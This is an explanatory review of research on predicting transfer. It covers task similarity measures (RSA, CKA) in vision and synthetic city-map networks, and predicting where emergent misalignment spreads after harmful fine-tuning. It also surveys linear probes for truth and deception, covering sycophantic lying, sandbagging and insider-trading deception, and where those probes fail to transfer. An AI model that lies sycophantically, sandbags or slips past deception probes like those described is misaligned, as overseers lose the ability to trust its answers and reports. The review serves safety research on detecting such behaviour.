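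RSA takes much less computation than *Taskonomy*, although Dwivedi and Roig give no figure for the saving. It replaces years of GPU time with one pass of a few hundred images through each existing network. With more than 400 images, the ranking for Pascal VOC correlated above 0.99 with the ranking from 2,000 images. Comparing a new task with the others still requires a network for that task, but the network can be small. On 14 of the *Taskonomy* tasks, small networks trained on about 10,000 images from a single building gave similarity rankings that correlated at 0.84 on average with those from the full networks. Stopping training early also works to some extent, since the Pascal VOC ranking a tenth of the way through training correlated at 0.88 with the final one.

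### Seven tasks about the same map

In the vision experiments, the networks being compared were also the ones that supplied the transferred features. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, compared the representations of one set of networks with transfer in a different network. The inputs were code numbers for 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people. The numbers were random, so they revealed nothing about location, and the networks never saw any coordinates. They saw only questions and answers written as text, such as the code numbers of two cities followed by the distance between them. There were seven tasks:

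- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside the shape formed by several others
- the perimeter of a shape
- whether two line segments between cities cross.

Park trained small six-layer transformers on one task each, with three random seeds per task, and compared their representations of the cities using linear CKA. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from networks trained on six of the tasks, but the arrangement of the cities still differed considerably, forming thin threads in networks trained on distance and a sheet in those trained on angles. Excluding the crossing task, CKA between networks trained on different tasks went as low as 0.48, and distance had lower scores with the other tasks at every layer Park examined.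 The crossing task never trained successfully alone, and its CKA with the other tasks was close to zero.

That failure is a useful control because the crossing networks read the same kind of code numbers as the others. Their near-zero scores suggest that shared inputs alone don't produce a high CKA here. Chance similarity is also small, since unrelated networks would average at most about 0.06 with representations of 256 numbers and about 4,500 cities.

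Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one. Every pair of different task combinations in Park's main comparison had a CKA above 0.84, and the average was around 0.85 in the later layers even when the two networks had no task in common. This supports the idea that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, which is one proposed reason for the convergence described by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* (2026), a shorter account of the same framework, reports that all the models contained a linear map of the world. Training on several tasks amplified this map until it dominated the directions of highest variance, which CKA weights most heavily. Part of the rise in CKA may therefore reflect the amplification of a map that the single-task networks already had, rather than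 a new similarity in what the networks represent.

### Teaching new cities through one task

Park then trained one network on all seven tasks, and it learned them all, including crossing. The strongest directions of variance in its representations showed a recognisable world map. If all seven tasks use this map, a network that learns a new city through one task should be able to use it in the others.

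To test this, Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of a single task, each involving at least one of the new cities. The training data also included 20,000 of the original examples to prevent forgetting, and 256 examples of each task without Atlantis so that the network would keep answering all seven tasks. Park repeated this for each task to produce a transfer matrix, averaging the values over four seeds.

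The transfer scores are normalised so that 0 means no improvement over the network before fine-tuning and 1 means the network does as well on Atlantis as on ordinary cities. For tasks with a numerical answer, the score uses logarithms of the error. If the typical error for Atlantis is 1,000 before fine-tuning and 100 afterwards, and the error for ordinary cities is 10, the score is log(1,000/100)/log(1,000/10) = 0.5.

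Teaching a model about Atlantis through angles improved its answers on every task, while teaching it through distances improved only its answers about distance. If training on one task helped the others a lot, training on the others tended to help that task little, though this pattern was noisy.

Surprisingly, these scores correlated with CKA between the single-task networks, which had trained from scratch on separate tasks and shared no weights with the seven-task network. The seven-task network had apparently merged all the tasks into one map. Park plots the relation for each pair of tasks, saying in one place that CKA "partially" predicts transfer and in another that it "weakly" does. So the link is looser than in the vision experiments, as one would expect when similarity and transfer are measured in different networks.

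Teaching through angles also helped with distance, but teaching through distances didn't help with angles. A symmetric score like CKA can't capture this difference because it has only one value for the pair.

### Two teachers at once

In practice, people usually fine-tune on several tasks together. Park wrote down a simple prediction for pairs of tasks:

Imp_i(D_j ∪ D_k) = max(Imp_i(D_j), Imp_i(D_k)).

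Here Imp_i is the normalised improvement on task i, and D_j and D_k are the sets of Atlantis examples for tasks j and k. Under this rule, a network fine-tuned on both sets should do as well on each task as the better of the two networks fine-tuned on one set alone. Suppose that fine-tuning on angles alone gives an improvement of 0.8 on compass directions, and fine-tuning on distances alone gives 0. The predicted improvement from fine-tuning on both is then 0.8, which would mean that adding the distance examples neither helped nor harmed performance on compass directions. A result of 0.5 would mean that they did harm.

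The prediction is reasonable because the two sets of examples describe the same map and never contradict each other. Each task kept its full 100,000 examples, so a shortfall can't come from training on fewer examples of the more helpful task.

Park tested all 21 pairs on all seven tasks, which gives 147 predictions. The pairs that did markedly worse than their better member all included distance, and the 6 pairs with distance separated clearly from the 15 without it. Random variation would, if anything, have blurred this pattern. The rule uses the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to be too high, so it should slightly overestimate every pair. This bias is largest when the two teachers are about equally good, so it should be smaller for pairs with distance, which was such a poor teacher that the other task would nearly always have supplied the higher score.

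The representations changed correspondingly. Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from the network's representations of 4,000 ordinary cities, then applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors for Atlantis were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it didn't. The network could answer questions about distance to the new cities, but it had apparently stored their locations outside the shared map.

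A network trained on the Atlantis cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis was not the problem. The distance examples also contained enough information, since distances to three known cities that don't lie on one line fix a point on a flat map. The problem therefore seems to be how fine-tuning changes the weights.

### How much depends on distance

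Park calls a task divergent if networks trained on it alone have low CKA with networks trained on other tasks, and concludes that divergent tasks harm the learning of new cities. But the distance task is the only example. Six tasks trained successfully alone, so even if CKA were unrelated to harm, the one harmful task would have the lowest CKA one time in six. The four seeds, and the same pattern in a network with about four times as many weights, make it more certain that the distance task does harm in this setting, but they don't add a second divergent task.

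Crossing doesn't fit the definition neatly. It had even lower CKA than distance, but pairs that included crossing without distance didn't show the marked shortfalls. Excluding it is sensible because its low CKA came from a failure to learn the task at all, but this means low CKA alone can't identify a harmful task.

The correlation between CKA and transfer may also depend heavily on the distance task. Excluding the crossing task leaves 30 directed pairs of tasks but only 15 CKA values, since CKA is symmetric. Ten of the 30 pairs involve distance. In five of those, distance is the teacher, so CKA is low and transfer is close to zero. These five points could produce much of a weak correlation. Recomputing it without distance would show whether CKA also predicts transfer between the other tasks.

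Park describes the findings as correlational and doesn't claim that raising a task's CKA would improve transfer. A task's CKA and its transfer could both result from something about how this kind of network learns to calculate distances. A stronger test would add a dozen new tasks about the same map, rank them by CKA, and publish the expected order of harm before any fine-tuning.

### Related tasks can need different inputs

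In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to calculate properties of permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers 1 to n. They had a better way to identify related tasks in advance, using known theorems to find eight pairs of related properties.

One such pair is descents and recoils. A descent is a place where a number is followed by a smaller one, so the permutation 3, 1, 4, 2 has two. The recoils of a permutation are the descents of its inverse, which lists the position of each number in order. The inverse of 3, 1, 4, 2 is 2, 4, 1, 3, which has one descent, so the original has one recoil. Both tasks use the same counting procedure, but on different lists.

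Networks trained on related properties had an average CKA of 0.14, versus 0.09 for other pairs. Shuffling the property labels gave a p-value of 0.015. Both averages are low compared with the roughly 0.06 that unrelated networks of this size could reach by chance. But when Meng, Yang and colleagues gave the second network the correctly transformed input, such as the inverse permutation for recoils, CKA rose for all eight pairs and was higher than with an incorrect transformation.

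Two networks that have learned the same procedure for different versions of the input can look unrelated when compared on identical inputs, even though one might be an excellent starting point for learning the other's task. Researchers can correct for this only if they know the transformation between the two versions, which is rarely possible outside mathematics.

Meng, Yang and colleagues also measured transfer, but their transfer results can't be matched pair by pair with their similarity scores. Their CKA scores for related pairs come from networks trained on single properties of permutations, while their clearest transfer result comes from networks trained on several tasks with whole numbers. One network was pretrained on eight tasks, including giving the number after a given one. It then learned from only 20 examples to give the number before a given one, with 72% accuracy. Removing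 the number-after task from pretraining lowered the accuracy to 17%, and a network pretrained on four tasks that didn't include it reached 0.3%.

However, a network trained on sixteen tasks, including the same related one, reached only 21%. It had seen fewer examples of each task, and doubling its training raised the figure to 36%. The learning rate used for fine-tuning also mattered. On the permutation tasks, pretraining on sixteen properties added 11.7 percentage points at one learning rate and 3.0 at a higher one. CKA between the pretrained networks would be the same in both cases, so its correlation with transfer can depend on the fine-tuning settings.

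### Predicting where harmful answers spread

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data causes bad behaviour elsewhere, is another test case. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined whether the original model's representations can be used to predict which prompts will be affected. They used six open models with 14 to 32 billion weights and four sets of fine-tuning data: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The study covers 12 of the 24 possible combinations of model and dataset.

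The prediction uses one network and no fine-tuning:

1. Run the fine-tuning prompts through the original model and average their activations at a middle layer.
2. Run a new prompt through the same model and record its activations at the same layer.
3. Take 1 minus the cosine between the two as the distance.

The distances from the average training prompt to every test prompt are like one row of a dissimilarity matrix. The measured transfer is also like one row of a transfer matrix, with a fine-tuning dataset as the source and each prompt as a separate target.

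The test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of questions that real users asked chatbots. Li, Dai and colleagues started with 2,000 of these questions and kept the 822 that a model instructed to be evil could answer harmfully. They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 rate each of their answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (deeply harmful).

Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data drew more harmful answers in all 12 combinations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the models before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07. This control matters because the original models should have shown the same trend if prompts near the medical data invited worse answers from any model, or if the judge marked those answers more severely.

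### Bins, layers and the judge

Li, Dai and colleagues computed the correlation of −0.73 from averages over groups of prompts, not from individual prompts. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into about 42 bins of up to 20 prompts, and correlated the bins' average distances with their average ratings. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts at a similar distance, which makes the correlation stronger.

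A rough calculation shows how much binning strengthens the correlation. If each prompt's rating is a straight-line function of distance plus independent noise, and r is the correlation across individual prompts, then the correlation across bins of 20 is about r/√(r² + (1 − r²)/20). A correlation of −0.22 across individual prompts becomes about −0.71 across bins. Distance would account for only 5% of the variance in individual prompts' ratings. With 822 prompts, this would still be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the trend is real. Distance would be good for predicting which broad kinds of prompt are at risk, but poor for predicting whether a particular prompt will get a harmful answer.

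The reported figures also come from the layer with the strongest correlation in each combination. With 42 bins, an irrelevant measure would typically give correlations within about 0.16 of zero. The strongest of 50 independent layers would reach about 0.35 by chance, but neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Choosing the layer can't explain −0.73. The comparison with the original models is slightly unfair, though, if their −0.07 comes from the layers where the fine-tuned models had the strongest correlations. Li, Dai and colleagues also show that the correlation is present across many layers, which matters more than its strongest value.

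The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed moderately with people, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between its ratings and human ratings on 200 answers. Its average correlation with two other models on 1,000 answers was also 0.60. Random errors by the judge would mostly cancel within bins, and any that remained would weaken the trend. A systematic error, such as exaggerating the harm in answers that resemble bad advice, would be more serious. The flat result for the original models rules this out only partly, because those models gave little bad advice.

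Some of the trend may come from how much freedom a prompt allows. A request for advice leaves room for harm, while a request to translate a sentence leaves very little. For the three advice datasets, which account for 8 of the 12 combinations, prompts that allow more freedom are also closer to the training data, so the two explanations can't be told apart. Freedom and closeness don't go together in this way for insecure code, and the average correlation for four models trained on it was −0.75 on the unfiltered 2,000 prompts, so the prediction doesn't depend entirely on freedom. Comparing prompts that allow equal freedom would separate the two explanations for the advice datasets.

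The choice of distance measure can also change the result. For Gemma-3 trained on insecure code, straight-line distance gave a positive correlation and cosine distance gave a negative one. That model's activations vary greatly in length but hardly differ in direction, so straight-line distance mostly measured length, which cosine distance ignores.

The prediction stopped working when changes to the prompt left its meaning the same. Li, Dai and colleagues added 200 different pieces of random text to the end of each of eight standard questions. These additions changed the ratings considerably, but distance hardly predicted the changes, with correlations of −0.06 to −0.12 in three models. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own ratings predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but it can be found only after someone has fine-tuned the model and rated its answers.

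### Is there one direction for misalignment?

If harmful training mainly affects nearby prompts, different datasets might change a model in different ways. This conflicts with a 2025 claim by Soligo and colleagues, whose results suggested that emergent misalignment has one shared representation whatever data caused it. According to Li, Dai and colleagues, Soligo's team used differences between average activations to extract a direction from each misaligned model. Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets gave similar directions, mostly with cosines above 0.8, and changing a model's activations along such a direction could increase or reduce misalignment.

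Li, Dai and colleagues found the same similarity among datasets written as advice or ordinary conversation, but not when one dataset was code. The table gives the average cosine between directions from two versions of the same original model. "Aesthetic" refers to a dataset of unpopular tastes in things like music, and "as code" means the team rewrote a dataset as programming exercises while keeping its content.

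| Original model | Two fine-tuning datasets | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical, financial | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical, aesthetic | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical, medical as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical, aesthetic as code | −0.12 |

They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. If both models used the same direction, the second removal should also have lowered the rate.

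The original claim can reasonably be defended, because an average difference in activations includes everything that changed, such as a tendency to write code. Two directions can therefore have a low cosine even if they share a component for misalignment. The cosine of 0.46 between the medical dataset and its code version is consistent with this, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. Earlier work had also found that insecure code was less effective at causing misalignment than the advice datasets, and a weaker effect is harder to measure accurately.

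The removal experiment is harder to explain away, but it covers only one model at one layer. Its result is also odd from both points of view. Removing a direction unrelated to the medical model's misalignment should have left the rate near 4.5%, but the rate tripled. Removing a few random directions would show whether almost any such removal makes this model more misaligned.

It now looks unlikely that every kind of data shares a single direction. Both teams' results are consistent with a direction shared by datasets in the same format, which would appear as blocks in a transfer matrix. Format also affects how far misalignment spreads. Across the models and datasets that Li, Dai and colleagues tested, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions with the same content. The standard test questions are conversational, so part of this difference may arise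 because the advice versions are closer to the test format. Testing models trained on the code versions with code prompts would show how large that part is.

Li, Dai and colleagues use distance to argue against another general explanation, that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. When they instructed four original models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. With the instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma. Olmo's correlation was nearly the same after fine-tuning, at −0.65, so the distinction holds for three of the four models.

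### Whether the predictions could have failed

A correlation between similarity and transfer is more convincing if the researcher fixed the similarity measure before seeing the transfer results. The table compares the main predictions on this point.

| Prediction | Measured first | Measured afterwards | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA ranks sources for *Taskonomy* targets | RSA between finished single-task networks | accuracy of new readouts, from earlier work | yes, because the score uses no transfer results |
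| RSA ranks starting networks for Pascal VOC | RSA with a small network trained on the target | overlap after further training | yes, but the best four results were nearly equal |
| CKA predicts transfer for Atlantis | CKA between single-task networks | improvement in a seven-task network | yes, but Park noticed the link only afterwards |
| Two teachers match the better one | improvement from each task alone | improvement from each pair | yes, and it did for pairs with distance |
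| Distance predicts harmful answers | distance in the original model | ratings after fine-tuning | yes, but the results determined the choice of layer |

The prediction for two teachers was the easiest to prove wrong, because it gave an exact value for every cell and had no adjustable parameters. Its failure was also the most informative result in the city experiment. The other predictions concerned only order or trend, so many different outcomes would have counted as success.

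The predictions also differ in how much training they require beforehand. Researchers used RSA and CKA to compare networks that had each learned a task, so the right answers had already shaped the representations. Li, Dai and colleagues calculated their distance from the original model's response to the prompts alone. Such measures contain no information about the answers, a weakness Sweeney identified in a theorem. Replacing every harmful answer in the medical dataset with a sound one would leave all the distances unchanged, yet Domingues and colleagues found almost no shift in behaviour after fine-tuning on sound answers to the same prompts. Distance can therefore help to predict where a dataset's effects will appear, but someone has to read the answers to know whether those effects will be harmful.

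## Transfer of linear probes between kinds of falsehood

Unlike a task-transfer matrix, a probe-transfer matrix involves no further training of the network. The researcher records the network's activations on several datasets whose examples carry the same two labels, such as true and false. They train a linear probe on each dataset and test every probe on every dataset. A high score means that a single weighted sum of activations separates the labels in both datasets. It does not show that training the network on one dataset would help it with the other.

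The cells usually contain AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is always 0.5, so there is no need to subtract a baseline. A cell near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because reversing the probe's sign would make it almost perfect. The matrix also takes little compute, since ten datasets require ten small probes and filling the 100 cells then takes only multiplication.

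Researchers have used these matrices mainly to study how language models represent truth. The practical aim is to detect kinds of lies that have no labelled examples, which requires a probe trained on one kind of falsehood to transfer to others.

### Three accounts of truth

The table gives three accounts of how a model might represent truth in different domains, and what each predicts.

| Account | Probe trained on one domain | Probe trained on several domains, tested on a new one |
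|---|---|---|
| One general direction | works in every domain | works |
| A separate direction for each domain | works only in its own domain | chance |
| Directions of varying generality | works in some other domains | works in some cases |

A general direction could plausibly arise when training data puts true statements alongside other true ones and false alongside false, because a model that tracks truth can better predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that true and false statements become linearly separable in a one-layer transformer trained on such data.

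*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested the strictest version of this account. Before collecting data, Kumar predicted that every cell of a transfer matrix for deception would have an AUROC of at least 0.90. The results led Kumar to reject this prediction in Gemma 3 models of all four sizes tested, from 1 to 27 billion weights.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

The best-known evidence for separate directions comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly did not transfer between those sets and questions about biology or mathematics.

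In the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The exception was the pair trained on two of the general-knowledge sets, which had a cosine above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosines also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few neurons, most pairs shared less than 15% of those neurons.

Calling the probe directions "orthogonal" overstates how different they are. Random directions in this model's activation space typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are much more similar than chance. Finding that sparse probes select separate sets of neurons is also weak evidence that they use different information, because several neurons can carry the same information and a sparse probe may keep any one of them.

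Training on the other six datasets didn't make up for leaving one out, and neither did using a larger nonlinear probe. Azizian and colleagues tried building each dataset's probe as a weighted sum of the other six probes, but this also performed worse than training on the dataset itself. However, a single linear probe trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. So one direction predicted correctness fairly well in every dataset, although training on any one dataset wasn't enough to find it.

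### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue for directions of varying generality. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and a wider range of falsehoods:

- **Five kinds of truth.** These are definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Each of the first four has about 1,200 statements, half of them false, and the ethical set has 4,000 examples.
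- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answers a science or mathematics question on its own. It then sees the question again with a message from a supposed expert who prefers a particular answer. If the model abandons its first answer to agree, the new answer counts as a lie. In the honest examples, the expert prefers the model's original answer, so agreement alone can't reveal the label.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie.
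- **Earlier tests of deception.** These cover insider trading, role-play and sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test.

Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples from their own dataset. The table shows what happened elsewhere.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | either new kind of lying | about 0.55 |
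| Sycophantic lying | definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | the five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All the datasets together | each dataset | about as high as the best single probe |

The five kinds of truth form a block of high scores in the transfer matrix, and probes trained on them transfer partially to the earlier deception tests. The two new kinds of lying fall outside the block.

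The score of 0.28 is below chance partly because of the labels. In the expectation-inverted data, the true statements are the lies, so a probe that learned to recognise literal truth there would have its sign reversed on the other datasets. If that were the only cause, the other probes should also score close to 0 on the expectation-inverted data. They score about 0.55, so the instruction to pretend must change more than the sign.

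### Why failed transfer leaves a shared direction possible

A probe uses whatever separates its training examples, and the strongest cue may not generalize to other datasets. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The second is 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones in dataset A, but the reverse in dataset B. The smallest weights that separate A by a given margin are in the ratio 1 to 3. On B, a probe with weights 1 and 3 scores a true statement 1 − 9 = −8 and a false one 8, so its AUROC is 0. A probe trained on both datasets would use only the first neuron, which separates true from false perfectly in both, because the second no longer helps.

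Something similar happens with negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layers 4 to 10, the probes classified new statements of the same form almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". An early layer might encode only whether the city and country match, and a match makes a statement true without "not" and false with it. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement. A poor transfer score in one cell of the matrix may therefore reflect the choice of layer.

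Transfer also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues showed the model each statement without a question, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts, but when they asked the model to judge each statement, the average AUROC was 0.96.

The joint probe of Ying and colleagues shows that one direction separates truth from falsehood in all their datasets, but it is weaker evidence that the datasets share anything. If truth affected only the first neuron in dataset A and only the second in dataset B, a probe that added the two neurons would be perfect on both, even though the datasets had nothing in common. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones.

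A better test is to leave one domain out of the joint training, and the evidence from such tests is mixed. Azizian and colleagues found large drops in performance on the omitted dataset. In contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that training on three datasets instead of one raised the AUROC on a fourth by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models. Its averages exclude one dataset with below-chance transfer, on the grounds that the direction was present but pointed elsewhere. Even if that is so, a lie detector would still have failed on that dataset.

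The type of label may explain some of the disagreement. Azizian and colleagues predicted whether the model's own answer was right, which a probe might do by detecting the question's difficulty or the model's confidence. Ying and colleagues mostly gave the model statements written by someone else. The model may represent difficulty differently for different sets of questions, even if it represents the truth of simple statements the same way throughout.

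### Sycophancy before and after chat training

The low score on sycophantic lying could also reflect the difficulty of the questions. Science and mathematics problems are harder than statements about triangles, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes transfer badly to tasks with several steps. A probe trained on a counting task with two cities scored 0.57 on a version with five, while a probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82.

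Difficulty is an incomplete explanation, because the probes transferred better to sycophantic lying in base models than in chat models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has been trained further to behave as an assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the kinds of truth other than ethical and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The questions were equally hard for the probes in both cases, so something about chat training seems to have made the models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods.

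Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is only a correlation, and chat training changes many other things. The result also depends on how the probe was fitted. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Measuring the cell's value and the rate of sycophancy at several points during chat training would be more informative than comparing only the base and chat models.

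### The Mahalanobis cosine is a correlation

Ying and colleagues explain the pattern of successes and failures by the angles between probes, but they don't use the ordinary cosine. Let u be the weights of a probe trained on the source dataset, v those of a probe trained on the target, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations in the target data. Their measure, the Mahalanobis cosine, is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv).

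The two probes give an example x the scores u·x and v·x. Over the target data, the covariance between these scores is uᵀΣv, and their variances are uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv. The formula divides the covariance by the product of their standard deviations, so it equals the correlation between the two scores.

The correlation between two probes' scores can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine between their weights. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8 because their larger weights have opposite signs. But their scores correlate at 0.83, since the activations vary much less along that second axis. Another advantage of the correlation is that it can differ between transfer from A to B and transfer from B to A, because it uses the target's covariance.

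Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) argue that Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate link between angle and transfer because they used the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison with other layers, models and topics. The R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was always above 0.93, while the R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

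They also prove why the relation is nearly linear, and a simplified version of the argument shows how to interpret it. If the target's own probe separates the labels almost perfectly, its scores take roughly two values, one for each label, so the source probe's correlation with those scores is nearly its correlation with the correct labels. Let s be the difference between the source probe's average scores for the two labels, measured in standard deviations within a label. If the labels are equally common, the correlation with the correct labels is s/√(4 + s²). For normally distributed scores, AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

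| s | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Both columns measure how well the source probe's scores match the right answers, so they rise together, as expected. By the same formulas, the cell of 0.28 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.38, and a cell of 0.55 to about 0.09.

The cosine therefore explains transfer but doesn't forecast it, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled target data, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. In the follow-up paper, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte computed the cosine on one half of each target dataset and the AUROC on the other half, which comes close to measuring transfer twice. They acknowledge the need for labels and suggest finding the target direction without them. If the R² were still high with such a direction, the cosine could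 be used to forecast transfer.

### Removing directions

Ying and colleagues removed general and specific directions in turn to show that they coexist. They trained a probe on all the domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had five mutually perpendicular directions. All five worked in every domain. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

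They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained new probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in most others. Ordinary probes hadn't revealed these domain-specific directions, because a probe trained on one kind of truth usually worked on the other four.

In a separate experiment, they erased all linear information about one kind of truth at a time. Probes for the other domains still worked in their own domains, but some stopped transferring to particular domains while continuing to transfer to others. This is the best evidence for directions shared by some domains but not all, because neither a single general direction nor fully separate directions would produce such selective failures.

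It is less certain that the specific directions relate to truth. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the statements and their false versions, so a direction that works in only one domain may only detect how the wording of false statements in that domain tends to differ from that of true ones. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the generated data may contain such cues.

### What successful transfer leaves open

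Wording can also make transfer succeed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score a classifier can reach from simple features of the input alone. If a classifier trained only on the words of dataset A scores 0.90 on dataset B, a probe that scores 0.92 reveals little about the model. Garg applied text-only floors to four well-known probing studies, including one on truth. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

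Two probes can also succeed on the same data for partly different reasons. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), probes for rhetorical questions transferred between two datasets, but the transferred probe ranked the examples quite differently from the probe trained on the target dataset. The ordinary cosines between the two probes were typically 0.2 to 0.4. Two probes can both succeed and still disagree this much because an AUROC of 0.76 requires a correlation of only 0.45 with the right answers, as the table above shows.

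Even when two datasets share a direction, the model may not use it to produce its answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions, pairing each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction to the activations at one layer and measured the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Domain-specific directions raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

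These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 would turn even odds into only a 51% chance of the right answer. The test also favours the specific directions, because most of them came from factual datasets, while the general direction also covers sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The experiment therefore suggests that a direction that detects falsehoods well may correct them poorly, but it doesn't establish that the model doesn't use the general direction. Steering the model on questions where it tends to give in to the user would be a fairer test.

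### Restricting a probe to selected components

If probes trained on a single dataset transfer poorly because they rely on cues specific to that dataset, removing those cues should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play deception and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets, one where the model writes a report about its trade and one where it answers a direct question about whether it had inside information.

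They first found the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, then added them to the probe one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the target. The probe's weights still came only from role-play examples. With 8 to 15 components, the probe did nearly as well as one trained on the target itself.

However, this search uses target labels, so it could succeed even if the datasets shared nothing. About half of the 100 components would have a weight with the right sign for the target by chance, and the search can select them. Yoo and Skapars tested the result on target examples that the search hadn't used, which guards against overfitting but doesn't rule out these chance matches. Running the same search after shuffling the role-play labels would show how much of the improvement comes from them.

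Yoo and Skapars's other method avoids the problem because it uses no target data. They gave a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, then had it describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast should generalise. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice.

| Test data | All activations | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with target labels |
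|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. On the other insider-trading dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both datasets in the table, so the gain didn't come only from using fewer components. These results are direct evidence that the role-play data contained a more general signal than the one the ordinary probe used, though they come from a single model and a single source dataset.
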